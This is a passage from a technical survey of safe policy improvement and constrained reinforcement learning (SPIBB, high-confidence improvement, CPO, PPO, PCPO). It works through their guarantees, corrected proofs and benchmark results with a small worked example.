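They also bound F in terms of the amount of data. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, a million candidate value functions, 1,000 rounds of fitting and φ = 0.05, the bound on F falls below 100, the full range of values, only after about 10 million recorded steps. It reaches 1 after about 100 billion. These figures assume that the candidates can represent everything the fitting requires and that the data cover the new policy as well as possible.

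Worse coverage multiplies these figures by the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state, at any given time, to how often that state-action pair appears in the data. Mao and colleagues consider a finite ratio very likely, since the two policies can reach the same states. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) object in *Multi-Objective SPIBB* that such ratios can be arbitrarily large and are hard to estimate. Both can be right, because a finite ratio can still be very large. For example, it can exceed ten billion if the new policy always follows a sequence of ten actions that the old policy picks with probability 0.1 each.

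Mao and colleagues tested a practical version on standard simulated robot tasks but did not report a failure rate. Its normalised scores on 15 locomotion datasets totalled 1,162, compared with 784 for imitating the data and 1,041 for the best competitor. In a separate test with a strong constraint and each stage trained to convergence, performance rose almost continuously, while a competing method had severe drops.

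Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Wright (2016), in *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm*, prove a guarantee with no penalty for the shift in states. Their update shifts probability towards actions with higher estimated values, and the return improves whenever a term for the variance of those values exceeds a term for their error. The variance is taken across actions and averaged over the states that the *new* policy visits. With a simulator, the method can keep its errors small by running simulations from each state the agent reaches. On a chain of 50 states, it found an optimal policy in fewer than ten iterations. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of iterations when the update is repeated this way, and the theorem guarantees no gain if the old policy is deterministic.

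The lower bounds on value that Eshwar and colleagues introduced in 2025 also depend on exact expectations, because their consistency condition uses the average value of the next state for every state and action. If the machine's record contained a single "fast" choice, after which the machine happened to keep working, the sampled condition would allow a value of up to 2 + 0.9 × 10.526 = 11.47 for "fast". The true value is 11.00, so the estimate would no longer be a lower bound.

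### Choosing the step and the number of runs together

*Safe policy gradients*, an approach developed by Matteo Papini and co-authors, set the step size according to the sampling error. A policy gradient method moves the policy's parameters along an estimate g of the gradient of the return. Suppose that g is within e of the true gradient with probability 1−φ, and that the curvature of the return is at most L. A step of ηg then gains at least

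η|g| · (|g| − e) − ½Lη²|g|².

If e is at least |g|, no step has a positive guaranteed gain and the user has to collect more runs. Otherwise the best step size is η = (|g| − e)/(L|g|), with a guaranteed gain of (|g| − e)²/(2L). Since e shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, the guaranteed gain per run is largest when e = |g|/2, which gives a step size of 1/(2L) and a gain of |g|²/(8L). The number of runs needed to reach this e grows as 1/|g|², so steps near an optimum, where the gradient is small, need many more runs. A gradient a tenth as large needs 100 times as many.

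For the machine, with the probability of "fast" as the only parameter, the gradient is 5.04 and L is 4.95. Even if the gradient estimate could be off by half, the rule guarantees a gain of 0.64 for a step from 0.1 to 0.61, where the true gain is 2.10. This guarantee is much better than those from the earlier bounds, but it uses an L computed from the machine's closed-form return, and general formulas for L contain high powers of the effective horizon.

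The calculation also assumes new runs for every update. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) argue that earlier step-size methods of this kind are not safe on a fixed dataset. When these methods are applied repeatedly to the same data, they converge to the policy that is optimal in the model estimated from that data, even where the model is wrong.

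### Testing the new policy's return directly

*High-confidence policy improvement*, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed in 2015, needs neither ε nor a penalty for the shift in states. It estimates the new policy's return by *importance sampling*, the usual name for reweighting the old policy's runs. The new policy replaces the old one only if

weighted average return − margin ≥ old return,

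where the margin comes from a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's. The method also works when the state is only partly observed, since it never estimates how the environment moves from state to state.

The user first splits the data, searches for a policy on one part and tests it on the other. Using the same data for both would favour policies whose returns the data happen to overestimate. The same problem recurs if the user tries many policies on the test part, unless the margin allows for all of them.

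The difficulty is the variance of the weights. Each weight is a product of probability ratios, one per decision, and each ratio has a mean of 1 under the old policy. For the machine's usual update, the mean squared ratio is 0.2²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9 = 1.11, so the mean squared weight over H decisions in the working state is 1.11^H. Dividing the number of runs by 1.11^H gives roughly the number of runs of the new policy that would be equally informative.

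| Decisions per run | Mean squared weight | Largest possible weight | What 15,000 runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 5,200 |
| 50 | 194 | 10¹⁵ | 77 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 10³⁰ | 0.4 |

The penalty in the earlier bounds grows with the square of the effective horizon, whereas this variance grows exponentially. Laroche and colleagues cite a proof that the amount of data such methods need also grows exponentially. Hoeffding's margin is even worse because it depends on the largest possible weight. Satija and colleagues instead use an estimator with lower variance and a margin from Student's t-test, which is only approximately valid. If the largest weights are too rare to appear in the data, the sample variance is too small, and so is the margin.

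### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche and colleagues avoid the weights by restricting where the policy may change. Their method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB), counts how often each action was taken in each state in the record. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. The rest of the probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those taken at least N times. The algorithm estimates values in a model built from the observed frequencies, and alternates between evaluating and improving the policy until the policy stops changing.

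In a state with no data, the new policy therefore equals the old one and its expected advantage is zero, which removes the problem of the unvisited state. In the machine example, if there were too few records of "fast", its probability would stay at 0.1 and that of "careful" at 0.9, so the policy would not change.

Let X be the number of states, Y the number of actions, V_max the largest possible return, and Ĵ the return in the estimated model. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1−φ,

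J(π') − J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π') − Ĵ(π) − 4V_max/(1−γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2XY·2^X/φ) ).

Earlier theory required every action in every state to appear at least N times in the data, so a single untried action made the guarantee empty. In SPIBB, the user chooses N. The factor 2^X comes from estimating whole distributions over next states, and it makes the required N grow in proportion to the number of states.

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 states with four actions, γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The old policy's return was 0.4 and the best possible return was 0.6. At 95% confidence, an error term of 0.1 requires N to be about 33 million for each action whose probability changes. At N = 20, one of the values used in the experiments, the error term is 128, while returns lie between 0 and 1.

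The method nevertheless worked well at such settings. Laroche and colleagues repeated each experiment 100,000 times with new data and reported the average return over the worst 1% of repetitions rather than a failure rate. With N = 20, SPIBB was safe by this measure and came close to the best return on large datasets. With low thresholds and only ten recorded runs, it was slightly unsafe. Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved the average return but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, because the old policy took some actions so rarely that even large datasets contained them only once or twice. High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but more cautious on small datasets. Its best setting allowed a failure probability of 0.9, so the formal guarantee contributed little to its safety.

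A variant of SPIBB can lower the probability of a rarely observed action but not raise it. No theorem supports it, but it did better than the original in most of these tests. Laroche and colleagues also built a neural-network version, which replaces the counts with a measure of how close the recorded states are. They trained it 300 times per setting on a helicopter navigation task with 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. The standard algorithm's average return was significantly worse than the old policy's. SPIBB improved on the old policy's average return for any threshold of 1 or more, and on its average over the worst 10% of runs for thresholds of 8 or more.

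All of this assumes that the user knows the old policy's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where they must also be estimated from the data.

### A failed proof and its repair

A hard threshold treats an action seen 19 times very differently from one seen 20 times. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget B in each state:

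Σₐ e(s,a) · |π'(a|s) − π(a|s)| ≤ B,

where e(s,a) measures the uncertainty about an action and shrinks with the square root of its count. The proof that this method is safe assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next. The expected uncertainty at the next step must be less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty.

Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple problems. Suppose a state leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the record contains N visits to the first state, the final states have N/n visits each on average, so their uncertainty is at least √n times that of the first state. For any γ above 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. Above γ = 0.6, they found no randomly generated problem in which the assumption held for every state and action.

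The guarantee can be repaired by requiring that, in every state, the new policy's average estimated value be at least as high as the old policy's, where each action's estimated value is the average return recorded after it. With probability at least 1−φ, the loss is then at most B·G_max/(1−γ), where G_max is the largest possible return in absolute value.

The proof starts from the performance difference identity and splits each true value into its estimate and an error. The new requirement ensures the estimated part is not negative, and the budget limits the error part to B·G_max. Both limits apply in every state, however often the new policy visits it, so the bound has no penalty for the shift in states and only one factor of 1/(1−γ).

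The uncertainty measure is now √( (2/N) · ln(2XY/φ) ), without the factor 2^X. On the 25-state grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 requires B = 0.005. Moving a tenth of the probability from one action to another then takes about 27,000 records of each action, and moving all of it takes 2.7 million, compared with SPIBB's 33 million. The records must have independent returns, so repeated visits within one run can't simply be counted as separate records.

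In Scholl and colleagues' benchmarks, with 10,000 runs per algorithm, the best performer in the SPIBB family was another variant without a safety proof. The provably safe version did best with a failure probability of φ = 1, which guarantees nothing, and a budget of 1 or 2. Even with a smaller φ, a budget of 2 at γ = 0.95 would permit a loss of 40 times the largest return. Scholl and colleagues conclude that useful guarantees need huge amounts of data.

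### Reward and cost together

Satija and colleagues extend the soft method to several objectives by treating each cost as a negative reward. The user weights the objectives, and the algorithm maximises the weighted sum within the budget. In every state, the new policy must also have a non-negative estimated advantage for each objective. Their proposition is that, with probability at least 1−φ, no objective falls by more than B·V_max/(1−γ).

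This proposition has the same form as the theorem that Scholl and colleagues later corrected, and its advantages come from an estimated model. Scholl and colleagues know of no way to apply Hoeffding's inequality to such values, because the values are not averages of independent returns. Their objection seems to apply here too, and the natural fix would be to use the average recorded returns for each objective instead.

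The requirement is strict even with perfect estimates. In the machine, raising the probability of "fast" raises cost and lowering it reduces reward, so only the old policy is allowed. A fixed limit d leaves more freedom. Satija and colleagues point out that the user can add the estimated change in cost and an error term to the old cost return, and accept the policy if the total is at most d. This test requires the old cost return in absolute terms, which takes the number of runs calculated above. If no policy passes, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.

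They compared this method with a version of high-confidence policy improvement on 100 random 10 × 10 grids, where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid pits. The records contained 10 to 2,000 runs, and a method failed if its new policy did worse than the old one on either objective. Both methods kept the failure rate below the permitted 10% at every data size, and the budget method improved more on the same data once its budget was tuned. Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often, regardless of the amount of data. The formal guarantee does not explain these results, because at γ = 0.99 even the smallest budget tested, 0.01, permits a loss of V_max.

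A second experiment used the hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, and each treatment decision that was rare in the data had a cost of 10. The table gives the estimated returns for two choices of weights.

| Policy | Objective | Survival return | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted sum alone | survival only | 97.68 | 27.64 |
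| Budget method | survival only | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| High-confidence method | survival only | 65.95 | 13.37 |
| Weighted sum alone | both equally | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Budget method | both equally | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| High-confidence method | both equally | 86.37 | 2.58 |

When survival was the only objective, the unconstrained policy doubled the cost of rare treatments, while both safe methods stayed close to the clinicians. The high-confidence method probably did not change the policy, because its result of 65.95 matches the figure Satija and colleagues report for the clinicians on a test set. With equal weights, even the unconstrained policy met both requirements, so the constraints were not needed and did little harm.

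All the returns for the new policies are off-policy estimates, because nobody treated patients with them. One policy has an estimated survival return of 97.68, but it departs so far from practice that the estimate may be an error of the kind these methods try to exclude. Satija and colleagues warn that the results do not mean the policies are ready for use in intensive care.

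## From the guaranteed update to the algorithms in use

The update with both penalties takes steps that are too small for training neural networks, and nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. The algorithms in use replace its parts with versions that allow larger steps or need less computation, and each replacement weakens the guarantee. TRPO and CPO stay fairly close to the derivation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, keeps the surrogate but has no explicit trust region.

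### From a penalty to a trust region

TRPO maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the average KL divergence, although in the theory behind it, a penalty is subtracted from the surrogate instead. Schulman and colleagues explain that no single penalty coefficient works well across problems, or even throughout training on one problem. With the penalty replaced by a limit, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and Proposition 1 only bounds how large a loss can be.

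TRPO's theorem also uses the largest divergence in any state, but the algorithm replaces this with an average over the states in the data. Limiting the average only weakly limits the divergence in rare states. If the old policy spends 0.1% of its time in a state, an average limit of 0.01 allows a KL divergence of 10 there. The new policy could then almost always take an action that the old policy took once in 22,000 visits. Corollary 1 allows an average only because ε also covers rare states, and the trust region does not limit ε.

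### CPO's linearised problem

Even with a trust region, the exact CPO problem is too expensive to solve for a network with thousands of parameters. Achiam and colleagues therefore replace both surrogates with straight-line approximations at the old policy. The KL divergence is zero there and at its minimum, so it has no linear term, and they approximate it with a quadratic. The problem becomes

maximise gᵀx

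subject to k + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Here x is the change in the network's parameters, g and b are the gradients of the surrogates for reward and cost, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The constant k is J_C(π) − d, which is negative when the cost of π is below the limit d.

These approximations are accurate for small steps, but they add an error that Proposition 2 doesn't cover. Suppose the machine's policy has a single parameter θ and picks "fast" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), as a network with one output might. At δ = 0.01, the largest step the quadratic approximation allows raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.152. The linear approximation predicts a rise in cost return of 0.179, and the surrogate predicts 0.216. The true rise is 0.211, so most of the error comes from the linear approximation rather than from the shift in states. The actual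 average KL divergence is 0.0128, 28% over the limit.

The linearised problem has a closed-form solution when there is one cost. It has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / λ,

which follows the reward gradient minus ν times the cost gradient. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, requiring both constraints to hold with equality gives

λ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − k²/s) ) and ν = (r + λk)/s.

If this value of ν is negative, the cost constraint does not bind, so the correct ν is zero and λ = √(q/2δ). The same applies if k is negative and k²/s exceeds 2δ, because the whole trust region then satisfies the cost constraint.

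For example, suppose there are two parameters, H is the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so the step can be at most 0.1 long. The predicted reward rises by 3 per unit of the first parameter and by 4 per unit of the second. Predicted cost rises by 1 per unit of the second parameter and does not depend on the first. Without a cost limit, the best step is (0.06, 0.08), with a predicted gain in reward of 0.5. If cost may rise by at most 0.06, the formulas give λ = 37.5 and ν = 1.75. The step is then (0.08, 0.06), and the predicted gain falls to 0.48.

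The multiplier ν is the rate at which the predicted reward would rise if the cost limit were raised slightly, here 1.75 per unit. CPO calculates ν from scratch at each update. The primal-dual method that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison instead adds 0.01 times the current excess over the limit to the previous ν. If the excess stayed at 5, this method would need 35 updates to raise ν from 0 to 1.75.

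If k is positive and k²/s exceeds 2δ, no step in the trust region meets the constraint. CPO then takes the recovery step

x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b,

which reduces the predicted cost as much as the trust region allows and ignores reward. In the example, an excess of 0.12 would trigger the step (0, −0.1), which still leaves a predicted excess of 0.02 and gives up 0.4 of predicted reward. Achiam and colleagues justify this direction as the one that the constrained solution approaches as the overlap between the trust region and the cost constraint shrinks to nothing.

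### Conjugate gradients and the line search

The formulas contain H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b. The largest network in the 2017 experiments, for a simulated humanoid, had about 9,000 parameters, so H would have about 81 million entries. Instead of inverting H, CPO and TRPO use the *conjugate gradient* method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Stopping early leaves errors in the step's direction, length and predicted cost. The algorithm also estimates g, b, H and k from sampled runs, which adds sampling error to a problem that is already an approximation.

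A *backtracking line search* catches some of these errors by shortening the proposed step until sample estimates satisfy the original constraints. The open-source library OmniSafe documents an implementation of Achiam and colleagues' algorithm that makes up to 20 attempts. It normally rejects a step if the estimated reward surrogate falls, if the estimated cost surrogate rises by more than the remaining margin below the cost limit, or if the average KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target. The KL tolerance alone raises the excess in Proposition 2 by 22%. If the old policy is over the cost limit, a step passes the cost test as long as the predicted cost does not rise.

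The line search can correct errors from the linear and quadratic approximations and the conjugate gradient method, but not the surrogate's own error, because it checks the surrogate rather than the new policy's true cost. It also checks each step on the same data that produced it, so a step that looks safe because of sampling noise is likely to pass.

To leave a margin for the remaining errors, Achiam and colleagues use *cost shaping*. They add to each cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. The added term is never negative, so a policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets the limit on the true cost. Shaping also provides a signal before a rare cost occurs. But the size of the margin depends on the learned predictor and is unrelated to the penalty in Corollary 2.

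Safety also depended on how Achiam and colleagues estimated advantages. They combined recorded outcomes with a learned value function, using a parameter between 0 and 1 to set how far ahead the recorded outcomes counted. For the larger robots, setting this parameter to 1 for cost greatly overestimated the cost gradient and led to unsafe steps. They tried three values and chose 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well.

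### Clipping in PPO

PPO drops the trust region and changes the surrogate instead. For each recorded state and action, let u be the ratio π'(a|s)/π(a|s). With the clip range of 0.2 that Schulman and colleagues suggest, PPO maximises the average of

min( u·A, clip(u, 0.8, 1.2)·A ),

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 to the nearer end. Once an action with a positive advantage has a ratio above 1.2, raising its probability further gains nothing. The same is true of lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage once its ratio is below 0.8.

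If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the TV distance in each state would be at most 0.1 and the KL divergence at most 0.020. But clipping only removes the incentive to leave the interval. In the machine example, "fast" has a positive advantage, and its ratio reaches 1.2 when its probability is 0.12. "Careful" has a negative advantage, and its ratio does not fall to 0.8 until the probability of "fast" is 0.28. The clipped objective therefore keeps rising until the ratio for "fast" is 2.8.

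The objective is flat once the probability of "fast" exceeds 0.28, so a policy that always goes fast scores the same as one that goes fast 28% of the time. The policy that always goes fast has a TV distance of 0.9 from the old policy and a KL divergence of 2.3 in S, compared with the KL limit of 0.01 in CPO's experiments. Clipping therefore doesn't limit either measure, and if the old probability of "fast" were closer to zero, the TV distance could approach 1, its largest possible value, and the KL divergence could be arbitrarily large.

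In a neural network, a ratio can also move outside the interval because other samples change the shared parameters. A sample on the flat part of the objective contributes no gradient to move its ratio back.

Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic estimate of the policy's performance. It is a lower bound on the surrogate, but the surrogate can overestimate the return. If the machine raises the probability of "fast" to 0.12, no clipping occurs and the objective predicts a gain of 0.1007, while the true gain is 0.0999.

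Clipping nevertheless did well in the tests in "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms", which used seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each. The scores were scaled so that a random policy had 0 and the best result had 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, while the best KL penalty scored 0.74. The penalty's coefficient was doubled when the divergence was more than 1.5 times its target and halved when it was below the target divided by 1.5. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because one task ended far below the random policy.

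A later experiment suggests that the learning rate, and not only clipping, can keep the policy close to the old one. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping and tuned the other settings, which led to a small learning rate. The average KL divergence between successive policies then stayed within a trust region on all eight tasks tested. Schulman and colleagues had searched over clip ranges and penalties but kept the other settings fixed, so their version without clipping may have taken steps that were too large. The 2021 paper cites *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020), which found that PPO's trust region depends heavily on how the optimiser maximises the clipped objective, rather than on the objective itself. Both results concern averages, so neither limits the divergence in rare states.

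### CPO's experiments in 2017

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a narrower safe area. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The agents were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and, in Circle only, a simple humanoid. The table gives the number of runs per update if every run lasts its full length.

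| Task | Steps per run | Runs per update | Cost limit | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 770–1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 3,300 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 200 | 0.2 | 10 |

CPO kept cost approximately within the limit in all five tasks, and in the two point-mass tasks average cost stayed almost exactly at the limit. TRPO, which ignores cost, exceeded the limits, so the constraints conflicted with reward. The primal-dual baseline used the same trust region and line search as CPO. It usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In Ant-Circle, its cost rose sharply around iteration 350, when the ant learned to run, because the multiplier had not risen in time. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could reduce reward substantially.

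Fixed penalty weights were hard to set. In Ant-Circle, a weight of 1 produced agents with very high costs, while a weight of 5 produced agents that avoided cost and never learned to earn reward.

The main learning curves show the shaped cost that the algorithm constrained, except in Point-Gather, where Achiam and colleagues did not use shaping. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so wherever a curve is below the limit, the true cost is too. The main curves do not show how well CPO would have done without the margin that shaping adds, but a separate comparison of the true cost does. Violations almost disappeared with shaping, and CPO came close to meeting the limit without it. These curves are averages over seeds, so individual policies may have exceeded the limit even where the average did not.

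### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided a harder test. It includes 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot (Point, Car or the four-legged Doggo) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, compared CPO with the original TRPO and PPO, and with versions of both that add a Lagrangian penalty, a primal-dual method. Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

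The table gives results at the end of training, averaged over three seeds. Ray and colleagues divided each return by that of unconstrained PPO, and each excess over the cost limit by PPO's excess. An excess cost of 0 means the algorithm met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Excess, Point | Excess, Car | Excess, Doggo |
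|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

CPO removed only about 40% of PPO's excess cost, and with Doggo it was slightly less safe than PPO. Ray and colleagues report that CPO failed to fully meet the cost limit in nearly all the environments, while the Lagrangian methods more or less reliably enforced it. They attribute CPO's failures to approximation errors and infer that these environments are harder than the earlier tasks. They also note that the result contradicts the 2017 paper, whose lead author was one of them.

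The two studies tested slightly different algorithms, because Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping. This could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, since CPO nearly met its limits without shaping in the 2017 study. Sampling noise could also contribute. A batch for Point or Car contained 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the cost per episode had a standard deviation of 25, the average over 30 episodes would have a standard error of about 4.6, nearly a fifth of the limit.

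The Lagrangian methods used the same batches, so noise alone cannot explain why they did better. A more likely reason is that they respond to measured cost. If cost stays too high, the multiplier keeps rising until the cost falls, even if every prediction is wrong in the same way. CPO starts from a new prediction at each update, so it can repeat the same error. The Lagrangian methods were safer but had much lower returns, and PPO-Lagrangian's return with Doggo was almost zero. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and caution that the results do not represent each one's best performance.

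### Whether the surrogate tracks the true return

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested several assumptions behind TRPO and PPO on simulated robot tasks. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 recorded steps. The paper compared these estimates with a gradient computed from ten million steps. The agreement was poor on the humanoid task and worsened during training. In some cases, the estimate was uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with the more accurate gradient, although the agents were still improving.

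The learned value functions had a similar problem. On a walking task, the network fitted its training targets well, but its values differed from the true values by about 50%. Only the part of this error that varies between actions affects the bound. The network was still useful, since agents trained without one earned just over a tenth of the reward.

Ilyas and colleagues then moved the policy along its proposed update and compared the surrogate with the true return, which they estimated from a million timesteps at each point. Early in training, the two agreed fairly well. Later, with the usual amount of data, updates that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return.

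With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate matched the true return much more closely, but PPO's updates still consistently led to lower return. TRPO's failures at 2,000 steps therefore seem to come mostly from noisy estimates, whereas the bounds assume exact advantages. CPO's 2017 experiments used 50,000 or 100,000 steps per update, so the results for 2,000 steps may not apply to them.

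### A discounted prediction for an undiscounted limit

The bounds apply to discounted costs over an infinite horizon, but safety benchmarks usually limit the undiscounted sum of costs over a fixed number of steps, as Safety Gym does. The two sums can differ greatly. If an agent incurs a cost of 1 in each of 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode, the undiscounted sum is 25. At γ = 0.995, the discounted sum is 23.6 if those are the first 25 steps and 0.18 if they are the last 25.

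An update that moves costs later in the episode can therefore look like a large safety improvement while the total cost stays the same. The infinite-horizon value function also does not account for the time left in the episode. Five steps before the end, it can predict many future costs even though at most five more can count.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* measured the resulting error in 2024. It compared the predicted change in an episode's total cost with the actual change, at four stages of training and over 100 repetitions. The usual estimate, based on discounted advantages, had relative errors above 1, so it was less accurate than predicting no change, which would give an error of exactly 1. This happened even in a simple task where the cost depended only on the agent's position along a line.

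The paper's alternative calculates how the episode's total cost changes with the policy's parameters by following derivatives through each step of a differentiable simulator. It predicts the new cost, without discounting, as the old cost plus this gradient times the parameter change, and its errors were much smaller. The algorithm built on it, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), also adjusts its trust region. After each update, it compares the predicted changes with the measured ones and shrinks the region if they differ too much. Using recent prediction errors instead of a worst-case constant is practical, but it does not guarantee anything about the next update.

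The table shows the share of updates that violated the limit in areas the paper defines as safety-critical. All three algorithms ran on four differentiable robot tasks with five random seeds.

| Algorithm | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual | 12.0% | 64.4% | 74.6% | 51.8% |
| CPO | 6.0% | 30.7% | – | 24.6% |
| CGPO | 4.0% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 6.4% |

CPO has no figure for HalfCheetah because it did not find the best feasible policy there. On the other three tasks it violated the limit about half as often as the primal-dual method. This seems to contradict the Safety Gym results, but the table shows how often the limit was violated, while Ray and colleagues measured the size of the violations at the end of training. A method whose cost oscillates closely around the limit would violate it often and still have a small average excess.

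CGPO's advantage may come partly from its adaptive trust region and not only from its better estimates. CGPO also needs a differentiable simulator, or a learned model in its place. Its prediction errors were larger on HalfCheetah, where the simulator's derivatives were less reliable.

The theory itself does not require discounting. If the state includes the time step and the average TV distance is v at every step, the earlier proof gives an undiscounted penalty of

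H(H−1) · ε_C · v

for an episode of H steps. With 1,000 steps, the factor in front is 999,000, compared with 79,600 for the discounted penalty at γ = 0.995. The episode's cost cannot exceed 1,000 if each step costs at most 1, so the bound is vacuous once ε_C times v passes about 0.001. Matching the bound to the benchmark's limit would make it valid for that limit but even less informative.

### Why the methods often work anyway

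The theory permits large violations at the step sizes in use, yet these algorithms often improve reward and sometimes stay near a cost limit. One explanation is that typical problems are far from the worst case. In Point-Circle, Proposition 2 would allow an excess of 56 if ε_C were 0.01, but the measured cost stayed close to the limit of 5. Part of the gap comes from treating the problem as longer than it is. For the short runs of Point-Gather, the undiscounted penalty factor is 210, compared with 79,600 for the discounted one.

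The large-sample test by Ilyas and colleagues supports this explanation for TRPO, because the shift in states caused far less error at that step size than in the worst case.

Another explanation is that the algorithms' performance comes mostly from details outside the theory. Engstrom and colleagues studied "code-level optimizations", additions that appear only in implementations or that papers mention as minor details. They found that these account for most of PPO's gain in reward over TRPO and fundamentally change how the methods behave. The experiment without clipping also supports this explanation, as do CPO's sensitivity to its advantage estimator and the benefit of cost shaping.

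The evidence suggests that TRPO and PPO succeed for different reasons. TRPO's surrogate is often accurate enough when the data are good, so a mild problem and a modest step can explain much of its success. PPO's clipped objective permits arbitrarily large changes to the policy, and individual steps can lower the true return even with abundant data. Its success must therefore depend on settings that the bounds do not include, such as the learning rate.

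CPO needs a more accurate surrogate than algorithms that only maximise reward. Those algorithms can make progress as long as their steps point roughly the right way, but to enforce a cost limit, CPO also needs the size of the predicted change to be right. This would explain why errors that TRPO can tolerate led to persistent cost violations by CPO in Safety Gym.

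## Other ways of enforcing the cost limit

CPO handles reward and cost in one constrained step. Later work has changed how an update meets the limit, and in some cases what the limit applies to. Most of the resulting guarantees reuse Corollaries 1 and 2, so they keep the penalty for the shift in states.

### Improving first and projecting afterwards

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update into two steps. Its algorithm, PCPO, first makes a TRPO update that ignores cost, then moves to the closest policy that meets CPO's surrogate constraint. PCPO can measure closeness by KL divergence or by Euclidean distance between network parameters, but the guarantees cover only the KL version.

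When the old policy is feasible, the bounds are the same as CPO's in Propositions 1 and 2, and both grow with √δ. The proof uses the fact that projecting two points onto a convex set cannot move them further apart. The old policy meets the constraint, so it projects to itself, and the new policy stays within δ of it. This holds for the quadratic approximation of KL divergence that the algorithm uses, but KL divergence itself is not a true distance because it is not symmetric.

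If the starting policy violates the cost limit, δ in both bounds becomes δ + k²/(2s), where k is the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit and s = bᵀH⁻¹b, as in CPO's linearised problem. The added term is roughly the KL divergence needed to reach the constraint. For the machine with a limit of 0.2 and δ = 0.01, this term is 0.017, which makes the excess cost permitted by the bound 63% larger. However, PCPO can leave the trust region, so one update lowers the probability of "fast" from 0.1 to 0.044 and the true cost return to 0.194. CPO's recovery step leaves the true cost return at 0.261.

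PCPO's reward bound for infeasible starts is wrong because it leaves out the reward lost in the projection. Take a one-step problem (γ = 0) with a risky action that has reward 1 and cost 1, and a safe action that has zero reward and cost. If the old policy takes the risky action with probability 0.5 and the cost limit is 0.2, PCPO has to lower that probability to 0.2, so the return falls by 0.3. The published bound has γ as a factor, so at γ = 0 it allows no fall in the return. Adding ε/(1−γ), the most the surrogate can fall, to the allowed fall corrects the bound.

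In tests on two simulated robot tasks and two traffic-control tasks, PCPO averaged 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

### Solving for an ideal policy and fitting a network to it

CPO and PCPO both search directly over network parameters. In 2020, Zhang, Vuong and Ross, in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, solved CPO's problem over all possible policies instead. If the old policy is feasible, the solution has a simple form:

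π*(a|s) = π(a|s) · exp( [A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a)] / T ) / Z(s).

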